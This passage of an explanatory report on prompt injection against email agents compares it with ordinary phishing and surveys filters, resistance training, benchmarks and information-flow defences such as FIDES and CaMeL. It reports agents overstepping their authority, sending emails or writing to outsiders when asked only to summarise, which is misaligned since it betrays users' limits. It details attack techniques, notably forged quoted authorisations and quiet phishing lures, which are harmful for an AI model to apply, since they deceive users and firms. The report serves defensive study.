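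Cheap personalisation makes agents more dangerous as writers of phishing messages, but it also makes ordinary phishing a stronger alternative to injection. Injection is the better choice only if *s* × *a* > *o*. The invented figures used earlier put *o* at 2%, which is about right for a crude email, but an outsider can personalise emails for about $0.03 each, according to Czybik and colleagues. If we use their 10% click rate for *o* and assume that half of all people would click a link from their assistant, injection has to steer the agent more than 20% of the time to be the better choice. If we use the human writer's 24% instead, it has to succeed more than 48% of the time.

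## How well models and filters resist injected instructions

Injection beats ordinary phishing only if it steers the agent often enough. Developers use two defences to make it fail more often, and each lowers one probability in the chain from inbox to message. They filter incoming text to keep injected instructions from reaching the model, which lowers *r*, the chance that the agent reads the outsider's email. They also train the model not to act on injected instructions it does read, which lowers *f*, the chance that the model follows them.

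### Filters that screen the text

A prompt injection filter is a classifier, usually a small language model trained on examples of injected and harmless text. It scores each document, and the software blocks or flags any that score above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also stops more harmless mail. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft uses a filter called Prompt Shields and a technique called spotlighting, which sets untrusted text apart from the rest of the prompt.

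Researchers often compare classifiers by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, because it doesn't depend on a threshold. AUROC is the chance that the classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen attack than to a randomly chosen harmless text. A perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1, and one that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two of Meta's classifiers on 4,200 pairs of their test emails about confirming receipt of a contract. The emails in each pair differ in a single clause. One version falsely claims that a policy or an earlier agreement has authorised the assistant to act, while the other makes an ordinary request or says that an automated reply would be fine. The classifiers had to identify the version with the false claim. Prompt Guard scored 0.43, so it rated the harmless version as more suspicious slightly more often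 than not, and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59.

The researchers made this test hard on purpose. They left out the phrases that such classifiers learn to recognise, and they mentioned the assistant in both versions so that the word wouldn't distinguish them. They also gave the classifiers only the email, without the user's request or the company's real policy, and a careful person would struggle to spot the false claim from the email alone. The scores are therefore little evidence of how well the classifiers catch blunt commands. But the outsider chooses his own wording and has no reason to use the kind that filters catch. OpenAI reports that filters don't usually catch fully developed attacks, and compares the task to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

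### Training a model to discount what it reads

To train a model to resist injection, a developer gives it many tasks in which a document or tool result contains an instruction the user never gave. Training then makes answers that ignore the instruction more likely and answers that obey it less likely. Researchers trained Meta's Llama 3.3 this way to produce SecAlign-70B.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave SecAlign and the original Llama a tool for sending email and ran both on the paired emails. These are the shares of cases in which each model sent an email.

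| What the user asked for | Clause in the email | Llama 3.3 70B | SecAlign-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A read-only task, such as a summary | Neutral | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| A read-only task, such as a summary | False authorisation | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Replies where needed | Neutral | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Replies where needed | False authorisation | 97.7% | 99.8% |

The figures in the top two rows should be zero. The original model overstepped about half the time, and SecAlign, the one trained to resist injection, did so more often. The researchers suggest that SecAlign's training covered only recognisable injection patterns, or that it assumed agents should never act on outside content, which clashed with a set-up that allowed action when appropriate. The instructions to use the tool directly, without asking the user first, also pushed both models towards sending.

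The false authorisation added only about four percentage points for Llama and three for SecAlign. So even a filter that separated the pairs perfectly would not have fixed the larger problem, that both models wrote to people when the user had asked only for a summary.

A second test used about 4,300 injections that people had written for a public contest. Many were cruder, and neither model sent anything. The researchers had also told the models to warn the user about suspicious content. Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign flagged 54.6%. An agent that skips the outsider's email without warning Ruth protects her from that email, but her firm doesn't learn that someone is attacking it. But SecAlign is one research model, so these results don't show that the training used by the large developers has the same side effects.

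In *TrustMI*, Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) tried to make models less trusting without retraining them. They collected conversations in which the user makes a claim the assistant can't check, each with two helpful replies, one that relies on the claim and one that doesn't. They used these to learn how to adjust a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text, so that it relied less on such claims. They applied the adjustment while models worked through AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the results of an agent's tools. With the strongest adjustment, the attack success rate for Qwen3.5-27B fell from 33.6% to 7.1%.

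The protection came from distrusting the tool results, since adjusting only the user's messages didn't lower the rate. A mild adjustment only slightly reduced most of the six models' performance on ordinary tasks, while the strongest adjustment made some of them overly cautious. Lasnier and colleagues did not revise the attacks to get around the adjustment. They suggest that a developer could set trust separately for each source, high for a verified user and low for a web page. That would be awkward for email, because Ruth wants her agent to believe a supplier about a delivery date but not about what the agent may send.

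### What recent benchmarks measured

In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested agents on copies of six popular websites, including Gmail and LinkedIn. They planted text with a button or a link in places that ordinary users can edit, such as the location of a calendar event. The attack succeeded if the agent clicked the button or link. A click may not harm the user by itself, but it takes the agent to a site where the attacker writes everything the agent reads next.

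Each model faced the same 630 combinations of task and planted text, so the attacks were not adaptive. Agents clicked in 25% of runs, from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. Llama 4 Maverick clicked in 17%, but it completed only 22% of the ordinary tasks, so it may have missed some traps through incompetence. Developers have replaced most of these models, so the ranking is now less useful than the findings about small changes to the attacks. Buttons worked more than three times as often as links, and text that mentioned the user's task worked up to nearly six times as often as text that didn't. A fixed set of attacks can therefore understate what an attacker who kept trying variations would achieve.

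*AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) used adaptive attacks to test an agent working as an inbox assistant. The agent received one email at a time and chose an action, such as reporting it, replying or clicking a link. The emails were phishing aimed at the agent. One asked for the access token to a data service as part of a migration already under way. The researchers excluded explicit commands to override the agent's instructions. An attack succeeded if the agent chose to click a link or provide information, or drafted an unsafe reply. Software scored these choices, and nothing left the test environment.

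One model wrote the phishing emails. A second model revised the first model's instructions based on how the target agent behaved, and kept a revision only if it made the agent perform worse. All six agents in the main test had handled phishing emails from older public collections without error. When the emails were tuned against them, Qwen3.7-Plus and Kimi-K2.5 often missed the phishing and often complied. Grok-4.20 and GPT-5.4 missed many emails but complied less, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did fairly well. Claude Sonnet 5 caught every phishing email and never complied, whichever agent the emails had been tuned against.

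Tan and colleagues then wrote one set of instructions meant to work on any agent and tried it on nine more agents. Four of the nine detected fewer than 10% of the phishing emails and complied with more than 45% of them.

An agent counts as detecting a phishing email if it archives or ignores it, even without suspecting anything, but not if it replies with a harmless question. This may partly explain why agents failed to detect 51 of the 180 tuned emails but complied with only 21. The samples are also small. Many of the rates are multiples of one twelfth, which suggests about a dozen phishing emails for each pairing of an agent with a set of instructions. If so, Sonnet 5's perfect record covers roughly 70 emails, and its true failure rate could still be as high as about 4%.

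Emails that presented the request as the next step in existing work worked best, while urgency and displays of authority made the models less likely to fail. When the researchers used urgency and authority instead, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash caught every email. In Ruth's case, the outsider would probably do better with a quiet note about a late invoice than with a warning that something expires today. This is worrying for people too, because such a note has few of the signs that staff learn to look for.

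Developers publish their own figures in system cards, the test reports that accompany new models. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results from the card for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. The results come from a benchmark by the security vendor Gray Swan and give the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

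| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

On a single attempt, the success rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. The passage Schneier quotes doesn't specify what the injected instructions were meant to make the model do or whether the attacker revised them between attempts, so these percentages can't be compared directly with those from the two academic benchmarks. The figures for OpenAI's and Meta's models also come from a competitor's report. The nearest equivalent for Google is an earlier Gray Swan comparison, described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, in which success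 rates against models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 reached 92%.

Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card. Models change quickly, and Anthropic announced two more in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

A model's resistance also depends on the environment it operates in. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt had a 17.8% chance of success. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6% without Anthropic's added safeguards and 57.1% with them. A good score for a coding agent is therefore weak evidence that an agent that reads email will resist attacks.

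### From one attempt to a hundred

Anthropic has reported a 1% success rate in a test against an adaptive attacker, which PYMNTS describes as a meaningful risk rather than a solved problem. The reason is that an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *f* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

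With *f* = 0.01 and *n* = 100, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 63%.

For both Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 5, repeated attacks succeeded less often than they would have if each attempt were independent. On the benchmark that The Decoder describes, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of single attempts, 33.6% of the time within ten attempts and 63% within 100. VentureBeat attributes the same three figures to coding tests in an adaptive campaign, so the two accounts differ on the setting. Independent attempts at 4.7% would have given 38% within ten and 99% within 100. For Opus 5, a rate of 0.2% per attempt would give about 3% over 15 independent attempts, and the measured figure is 2.0%.

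The chance of success grows more slowly with repeated attempts than the formula predicts if some situations are much more vulnerable than others. Suppose an attack never works in 90% of situations and works one time in ten in the rest, for an average success rate of 1% per attempt. After 100 attempts, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded in the vulnerable situations, so the overall success rate is about 10%, rather than the 63% the formula predicts. Resending the same email may also add little to the chance of success, because the model may respond in much the same way each time.

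An attacker who learns from his failures can succeed more often than the formula predicts, because his later attempts are more likely to work than his first. This would be hard for the outsider to do in Ruth's mailbox, because he doesn't see how her agent responds to his emails, and somebody may notice and block him after a few attempts. But he could practise on his own copy of the same assistant and send Ruth only the version that worked.

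The attacker could also send one email to each of 100 employees. If each email has a 1% chance of success, he would steer one agent on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. But if all 100 employees use the same assistant, the attempts may succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 1% chance that he steers all 100 agents and a 99% chance that he steers none. The firm is then more likely to escape entirely than if the attempts were independent, but also more likely to have every agent steered.

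### Judging the action by its context

Filters and resistance training usually treat an injection as an instruction hidden in data. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian think this is the wrong thing to look for, because legitimate emails often contain instructions too. They propose judging the agent's action by contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. For example, a patient's test results may properly go to her doctor but not to her employer.

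Five features determine which norm applies. For a message from Ruth's agent to Owen about a supplier's bank details, they are:

- the sender, meaning whoever the request really came from;
- the receiver, who is Owen;
- the subject, whose information or interests are at stake, here the supplier and the firm;
- the type of information or action, a change of bank details;
- the "transmission principle", the authority for sending it, which depends on what Ruth has delegated.

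An attacker gives the agent a false value for one of these. He may pretend that the request came from Ruth, or that she has already authorised it. Even if the agent gets all five right, it must still decide whether the action serves Ruth's interests, and an attacker can try to mislead it about that too.

The researchers used this analysis to build an adaptive attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was working as an email assistant for a user who had not authorised it to send anything. The attack succeeded if the assistant sent an email. The original emails with a false authorisation succeeded in one of 150 scenarios (0.67%). A second copy of Sonnet 4.6 then wrote new emails and revised them after each failure, using comments from a model that judged how the assistant had interpreted the false authorisation. With three separate runs per scenario and up to 15 emails per run, it succeeded in 96.7%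 of scenarios.

It usually forged an earlier message from the user and quoted it beneath the new one. In one published example, the assistant identified the original email as an injection but treated the forged quotation as the user's own words.

Most of the gain seems to have come from this better lie rather than from repeated attempts, since the first email already worked in about 61% of cases. The attacking model started with an advantage because it could read the assistant's standing instructions and its own instructions recommended the forged quotation. A real attacker could prepare in a similar way, though, because the best emails also worked on models they hadn't been written for. Without revision, they steered Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 89.3% and GPT-5.4 in 63.3%.

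Whether an outsider gets more clicks from injection or ordinary phishing depends on which test resembles his situation. This comparison assumes, as before, that half of all people would click a link from their assistant, and also that every email reaches the agent. If he steers the agent 0.2% of the time, as in single attempts on Opus 5, 1,000 emails produce one click, compared with 100 for personalised phishing at a 10% click rate. At a 63.3% success rate, they produce over 300.

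That second figure is probably too high for phishing. The test counted any unauthorised email as a success, and a typical one confirmed receipt of something or acknowledged a training course. An agent might well be less likely to send Owen new bank details. Nobody received the emails, so the test didn't measure whether they would deceive a person.

In another version, the researchers told the attacking model not to claim the user's consent and to rely on arguments, for example that a delay would harm her. This rarely worked on Sonnet 4.6. It worked 79.0% of the time on GPT-5.2, but the attacking model sometimes claimed consent anyway, so the researchers treat the figure as an illustration.

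Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested whether agents overstep when nobody is trying to manipulate the context. In 300 scenarios, the user authorized the agent to handle a certain kind of request from a colleague, who then asked for something outside that range. When the colleague had made no earlier requests, the models complied in 30% to 36% of cases. After one to ten legitimate requests, the rate fell to 7.0% for Sonnet 4.6, 24.2% for Gemini 3 Pro and 24.5% for GPT-5.4. Ruth's agent may therefore be most exposed when it is new. An attacker who could shape those early exchanges might reverse the effect by leading the agent to treat the attacker's requests as normal.

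In a separate test, a colleague used one email thread to ask the agent to do something it was allowed to do, such as creating a ticket, and to write to someone outside the organisation, which the user hadn't approved. The table shows how often each model wrote to the outsider in 100 scenarios, with and without a sentence from the user saying that outside communication needed her approval.

| Model | No stated boundary | Stated boundary |
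|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 0% |

The models still did the permitted task at a high rate, so the boundary interfered little with their work here. With 100 scenarios, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Nobody in this test forged the user's approval. If the thread had contained a convincing fake message from her giving it, the sentence might have protected her much less. The sentence also covered only outside recipients, so it would not have stopped an agent from writing to Owen.

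### Two situations that look the same

The forged quotation works because the assistant can't tell it from a real one. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue from this that no agent can always get such cases right.

Suppose a supplier's representative emails Ruth, saying she agreed on the phone to have her AI agent send him next month's delivery schedule. The agent should send it if she did agree, but not if the writer is an impostor who invented the call. The agent has no access to her phone calls, and the email reads the same in both cases.

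1. There are two situations in which the agent has exactly the same information. Acting is right in one and wrong in the other, where an attacker has created the appearance.
2. Apart from chance, the agent's decision depends only on the information it has.
3. So it acts with the same probability, *q*, in both situations.

If it acts in the attack, it makes a mistake, which happens with probability *q*. If it doesn't act in the honest case, it also makes a mistake, which happens with probability 1 − *q*. The two error rates add up to

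*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1,

so at least one of them is 50% or more. An agent that always sends the schedule never fails an honest supplier and always falls for the impostor. One that never sends it has the opposite record.

An agent that can't tell an attacker's email from an honest supplier's may still seldom be wrong, because honest requests may be far more common than attacks. If one such email in 1,000 is an attack, an agent that always acts is wrong once in 1,000 cases. Whether it should act depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose that sending a schedule to an impostor costs the firm $100 on average, and that refusing an honest supplier costs $20 in delay. Always sending costs about 10 cents an email and always refusing costs about $20, so the agent should send it. If the email asked for a payment and a mistake cost $50,000, always paying would cost $50 an email, and refusing would be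 cheaper. The agent can't eliminate both kinds of mistake, but the firm can choose which it prefers for each kind of action.

Asking Ruth about the phone call can also give the agent more information. If she answers correctly, the two situations no longer look the same, so Premise 1 is false for this pair and the conclusion no longer follows. Other checks, such as a cryptographic signature that proves who sent a message or a record of approvals that the agent can consult, work the same way. A search of Ruth's sent mail might have exposed many of the forged quotations in the experiment, but the test assistant only had a tool for sending mail.

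However, each check covers only some claims. If the agent can look up emails, the outsider can refer to a phone call it can't verify instead of forging an email. The firm could tell its agents to ignore claims about phone calls, but then it would turn away some honest suppliers.

The proof in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* assumes a pair of situations that look identical and derives what follows. It doesn't show that an outsider will always find a claim that nobody can check. Whether such a pair exists depends on what the agent can verify, what the attacker controls, and which norm decides that an action is right. If Ruth's firm paid only invoices that matched an approved order, and its agents could consult the orders reliably, there might be no such pair for payments. The researchers expect these ambiguities to become more common as agents grow more autonomous, which is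 plausible but not part of the proof.

The argument applies to people as well as language models. Owen faces the same problem when two requests look identical to him, as any clerk would.

### How much further training can go

Developers have evidence that models are getting harder to steer. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the success rate of attacks within 15 attempts fell by almost two thirds on the same benchmark. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* refers to a test in Anthropic's own software, where attacks on a browser agent failed in all 129 scenarios. That result is impressive, but if the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks people will try, the true success rate could still be about 2%. OpenAI says most attacks it sees on ChatGPT fail because of its safety training, but its models barely improved on Gray Swan's benchmark between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6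 Sol.

OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent AI model" to resist social engineering better than a human agent, but says such a model won't always be feasible or cost-effective for a given application. It designs its products assuming that some attacks will succeed.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre is more pessimistic. In December 2025, David C stated its position that developers may never eliminate prompt injection completely. OpenAI made a similar admission the same month, according to The Decoder.

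These positions are compatible. A model can be more resistant than a person and still fail sometimes. The impossibility argument is also consistent with OpenAI's position, because the limit it describes applies to people and models alike, and a more capable model could make better use of whatever evidence it has. The centre's point is that a low attack success rate doesn't give a firm the guarantee it gets from a database that never runs a stranger's text as a command.

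The comparison with a human agent also leaves out how failures spread. If a convincing email fools one clerk in ten, the other nine may notice it and warn their colleagues. Copies of one model share weaknesses, so an email that steers Ruth's agent has a good chance of steering every similar agent in her firm. The transfer results suggest that buying assistants from several developers would help less than one might hope. An attacker who finds an email that works could therefore gain more by targeting models than people, even if the models make fewer mistakes on average.

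## Limits on links, recipients and requests for credentials

Some injected instructions will get past both the filter and the model. Ordinary software can still limit the damage, because the agent's text has no effect until a program displays it, sends it or carries out the request it contains. That program can follow fixed rules that the outsider's instructions can't change.

### A message to a person as a sink

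In March 2026, OpenAI compared an agent to a customer service clerk who can give refunds. Some customers will deceive the clerk, so the company doesn't rely on the clerk's judgement alone. Its payment system caps refunds, and other software flags likely phishing emails. OpenAI recommends giving an agent the limits that a person in its job would have.

A designer can use source-and-sink analysis to look for the paths that these limits should block. Ruth needs her inbox, so most of the limits have to apply to what the agent can do after reading it.

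OpenAI's stated goal is to prevent dangerous actions and transmissions of sensitive information from happening silently or without safeguards. The false login warning in Ruth's summary fits neither description, because the attack works only if she sees it and the warning sends nothing to a third party. A designer who counts only outgoing data and tool calls as sinks would overlook it.

Sending messages is one of an agent's risky actions because a message can lead its recipient to do something harmful. A firm whose agent must send messages can't remove this risk, so its software can only restrict what the messages contain, such as links, text written by strangers or requests for passwords.

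### What Safe Url checks

Safe Url is OpenAI's defence against leaks through web addresses, the route that the EchoLeak attack used to get data out of Copilot. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains the check:

1. A crawler records addresses it finds on the public web. It has no access to anyone's conversations or accounts.
2. When the agent is about to load an address, software looks for that exact address in the crawler's record.
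3. If the address is there, the agent loads it. The crawler found it without knowing anything about the user, so it is unlikely to contain her private data.
4. If the address isn't there, the software tells the agent to try another site, or warns the user that the link is unverified and may include information from her conversation.

According to the March article, the software detects when something the assistant learned in a conversation would go to a third party. It then either shows the user the information and lets them decide whether to send it, or blocks the transfer.

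The software compares whole addresses instead of searching them for secrets, so an attacker gains nothing by encoding the stolen data. The check is also stricter than a list of trusted sites, since a trusted site may redirect visitors to an untrusted one. However, it produces some unnecessary warnings. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links*, some website owners ask not to be catalogued, and ChatGPT then asks for confirmation of every link to their sites. OpenAI acknowledges that frequent false alarms can teach people to click through warnings without thinking.

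Safe Url does much less against solicitation. Suppose the outsider gets Ruth's agent to show her a link to a fake login page. The address can be the same for every victim and contain nothing about her. If the crawler has already found the page, the link should pass as public. If the page is new, Ruth may see a warning, but the warning is about information from her conversation, not the password she is about to type. When she submits the form, her browser sends the password to the outsider without involving the agent, so a check on the agent's transmissions can't catch the theft.

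OpenAI acknowledges in its article that the check does not guarantee that a site won't try to socially engineer the user. Three months after the article appeared, a researcher reported ChatGPhish, in which the false alert needed only a link with no private data in it.

Radware's imitation checkout page avoided the check in another way, because the user downloaded it as a file and the form sent her entries from her own browser. OpenAI uses a sandbox to run the small applications that ChatGPT builds. The sandbox can detect unexpected communications and ask the user for consent, so it might have caught the form if the page had run there, but it can't monitor a file that the user opens elsewhere.

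Safe Url should help if Ruth types her password into the chat, because an address containing the password would match nothing in the public record. The outsider would need some other way to get it out, such as an email from the agent. So the check protects a password that Ruth gives to the agent better than one she enters on a web page.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control covers more than web addresses. Software labels each piece of data, carries the labels along when the agent combines or rewrites the data, and checks them before the agent acts. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system of this kind built at Microsoft. Its integrity label shows whether an untrusted party could have influenced the data, and its confidentiality label shows who may read it.

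Combined data takes the stricter label of each kind. Suppose Ruth and Owen may read their thread about the late invoice, while Ruth and the outsider may read the outsider's email. The only person who may read a summary of both is the one they have in common:

{Ruth, Owen} ∩ {Ruth, outsider} = {Ruth}.

The summary is also untrusted, because the outsider wrote part of what went into it.

A firm can then set two basic policies. The first lets the agent take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if nothing untrusted influenced that action. The second lets the agent send information only to people allowed to read it. If an action would break either policy, the software blocks it, regardless of the model's output.

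Applied simply, the first policy would make an email agent nearly useless, because a single stranger's email would stop it from doing anything consequential for the rest of the session. FIDES gets around this by hiding untrusted text from the model that makes the decisions. If Ruth asks for a summary of the weekend's mail and wants it sent to Owen, it works like this:

1. The main model requests the mail. Software stores the untrusted text and gives the model placeholders for it.
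2. The main model asks a second model to summarise the stored text. The second model has no tools, and its summary goes into storage behind another placeholder.
3. The main model requests a message to Owen with that placeholder as the body. Software inserts the summary as it sends the message.

The main model chooses the action and the recipient without reading the outsider's words, so the outsider can't add an action or change who gets the message. Sometimes the right action depends on what an email contains, such as whether anyone has asked for a meeting. The main model can then have the second model answer only yes or no. The outsider might make that answer false, but he can't put an instruction in it.

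CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), has the model write a short program to carry out the user's request. A special interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks those records before every tool call. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the company LaunchSafe, reports that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded, but it used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

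Costa and colleagues used the same benchmark. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent running GPT-4o and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. But the checks made the agents a good deal less useful. These are the shares of tasks that agents running OpenAI's o1 completed when not under attack.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
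|---|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack messages | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |

With o1 and the policy checks on, FIDES's average over the four types falls from 84% to 61%. Costa and colleagues conclude that the loss of usefulness is modest, but FIDES completed only 6.3% fewer tasks than the ordinary agent when the checks were off. A newer model might recover some of the loss by handling placeholders better, as o1 did compared with GPT-4o, but it can't recover tasks that the policy forbids. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and a system that doesn't let untrusted text direct a payment should refuse those.

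The labels in this test were also better than a firm could expect, because the researchers knew in advance where the attacks would come from. They marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A firm would have to label every source correctly without that knowledge, and Narisetty and colleagues note that a user who pastes in a stranger's text can make the labels wrong from the start.

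Microsoft's software for building agents now includes FIDES as an experimental feature. A developer can set it to block a forbidden action or ask a person to approve it. If the developer forgets to label a tool, the software treats the tool's output as untrusted and public. Treating the output as untrusted helps guard against injection, but treating it as public puts private data at risk, because the contents of an unlabeled mailbox would count as safe to publish.

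Narisetty and colleagues also object that researchers have mostly tested these systems against fixed sets of attacks. Twelve earlier defences, including filters and special training, looked strong in such tests, but most then failed more than 90% of the time against attackers who adapted to them. In the company's own trial, Progent, a system that checks each tool call against rules about what the agent may do, cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written with Progent in mind did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. These results are encouraging, but the trial used one small model and one attack template.

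### When only the words change

If an agent fixes its plan before reading untrusted data, an attacker can't change who receives an email but can still change what it says. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send the day's schedule to his boss. The assistant plans to read the calendar and email the boss before it looks at any calendar entry. An attacker who plants an entry therefore can't add a step or change the recipient, but can rewrite the body of the email at will. Three of these researchers also worked on CaMeL, and they describe the same weakness in designs where the model writes a program.

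According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers explicitly leave out attacks that only turn one text into another. Costa and colleagues also leave them out. They don't count it as a success for the attacker when one of the benchmark's injections makes the assistant praise a travel destination to its user, because this neither changes what the agent does nor leaks anything. By default, FIDES treats a reply to the user as inconsequential.

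That is a reasonable boundary for a system that protects data and tools, but it excludes the attack on Ruth. In step 2 above, the second model reads the outsider's email and could write that her purchasing access expires today. No policy would stop the agent from showing her that summary. According to Microsoft's documentation, developers can do without FIDES if an agent has no privileged tools, since "the worst case is a wrong answer, not a wrong action". But a wrong answer is enough for phishing, because Ruth would act on it herself.

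Messages to colleagues can also get through. The policy that Costa and colleagues applied to email in their tests allowed a message if its recipients could read the contents and it included no untrusted link, even when untrusted text had influenced the agent's decision to send it. If the outsider emailed only Ruth, this policy would block the agent's message to Owen, because he isn't one of the email's readers. But if the outsider copied Owen in, the agent could write to him about new bank details without a link. The firm could prevent this by applying the stricter policy to email, which stops the agent from sending anything once untrusted text has influenced it, but the agent would then refuse some honest requests, such as answering a new customer's question.

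Costa and colleagues point out that the untrusted text still carries its FIDES label, so an application could mark the text for the user or refuse to show it. With a mark, Ruth would at least know that the warning came from a stranger's email. The mark would help less on a morning when most of her mail came from outside, because most of her summary would be marked too.

The firm could also restrict the second model to fixed answers when it writes for Ruth. For each email, the model might choose a category, mark whether there is a deadline and give a date. Software would turn these into a line such as "New sender, about account access, deadline today." The outsider could still make his email look urgent, but he couldn't write the warning in the assistant's voice. Ruth would get an index of her mail instead of a summary, so she would have to open more emails herself.

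*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) applies a similar restriction to web pages. The agent never sees the parts of a page that outsiders can write. It has to query a separate model about those parts, and that model can reply only in a restricted form. An instruction to sign in again at a false address therefore can't reach the agent, and no attack succeeded on the WASP benchmark. The attacker can still try to falsify the answers, so the agent might receive the wrong price for a product even though it stayed on its task.

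### Links

Narrower controls are easier to add to an existing assistant. The chat application could remove every link that came from untrusted content, or show the full address and its source without making it clickable. Either control would stop an outsider's login page from appearing as a button in Ruth's summary, but would have been less effective against Radware's earlier lures, since a file isn't quite a link. The outsider could still have the agent spell out the address and ask Ruth to type it, though this is more work for her and looks odder.

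The firm should also turn off link previews where its assistant works through a chat service. Services such as Slack fetch any address posted in a conversation to show its title and a picture (Willison, 2024). An agent that posts an address containing private data therefore leaks the data before anyone clicks. PromptArmor, a security vendor, warns of the same problem with agents that people use through Telegram. Applications that post to Slack can switch off previews for their messages, and readers lose only the title and picture.

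Removing links makes an agent less useful, because people often want them. In one of the AgentDojo tasks that Costa and colleagues ran, the user asks for a password reset link from his mailbox. Their system, FIDES, failed to return the right link because it didn't distinguish trusted senders from untrusted ones. A firm could allow links only from verified senders, but a criminal who had broken into a verified supplier's account could still send them.

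### Recipients, templates and sending limits

A list of approved recipients would stop the agent from emailing the outsider, but Owen would have to be on it because Ruth writes to him all the time. A better rule is that the agent may write only to people Ruth names in her request. Costa and colleagues describe a policy of this kind, under which untrusted content may supply the body of a message but not its recipient. On Monday Ruth asked what needed her attention and named nobody, so under this rule the agent couldn't write to Owen. The rule also prevents Ruth from having the agent answer whoever needs an answer.

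This rule doesn't help once Ruth names Owen as a recipient. Suppose she asks the agent to tell him what the supplier said about the late invoice. If the agent mistakes the outsider's email for the supplier's, it could include the outsider's bank details in the message she requested.

Fixed templates can deal with that case. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that only selects from predefined actions, some with blanks to fill in. Ruth's firm could write a template with blanks for an invoice's number, amount and due date but none for a bank account. Owen would take the account number from the firm's supplier records, as he should anyway. Each blank has to accept only a number or a date, because the outsider could put a whole paragraph into a blank that accepted any text. Templates suit routine notices, but the agent couldn't use them to explain a disputed delivery or apologise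 to a customer.

Like the cap on refunds, sending limits don't protect the first person who receives a false message, but they reduce the number who receive one. They can also stop a worm. In the earlier example, each agent wrote to 50 people and affected two more agents on average. If the firm capped messages at 20 recipients, that average would fall to 0.8 and the outbreak would end after about 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 agents. The cap would also delay a genuine notice to 50 customers until a person approved it.

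### Less history for each task

An agent can't put Owen's promise to pay by Friday into a false message if it has never read about the promise. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) tested a way of giving an agent only the information its task requires. One model reads the user's request and selects the relevant information. A second model sees only that selection and deals with the outside party. The outside party can't influence the selection because the first model makes it before the conversation begins.

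The AirGapAgent paper tested an attacker who asks for private information under a false pretext, such as an alien invasion that the information would help to stop. An ordinary agent running Gemini Ultra protected 94% of private data against plain questions but only 45% against this attack. The AirGapAgent version protected 97%, with a small loss of usefulness. The tests used 2024 models, single-question attacks and invented profiles with separate entries for things like a name or an allergy. A mailbox is harder to divide because one thread may contain an invoice, a promise and some gossip.

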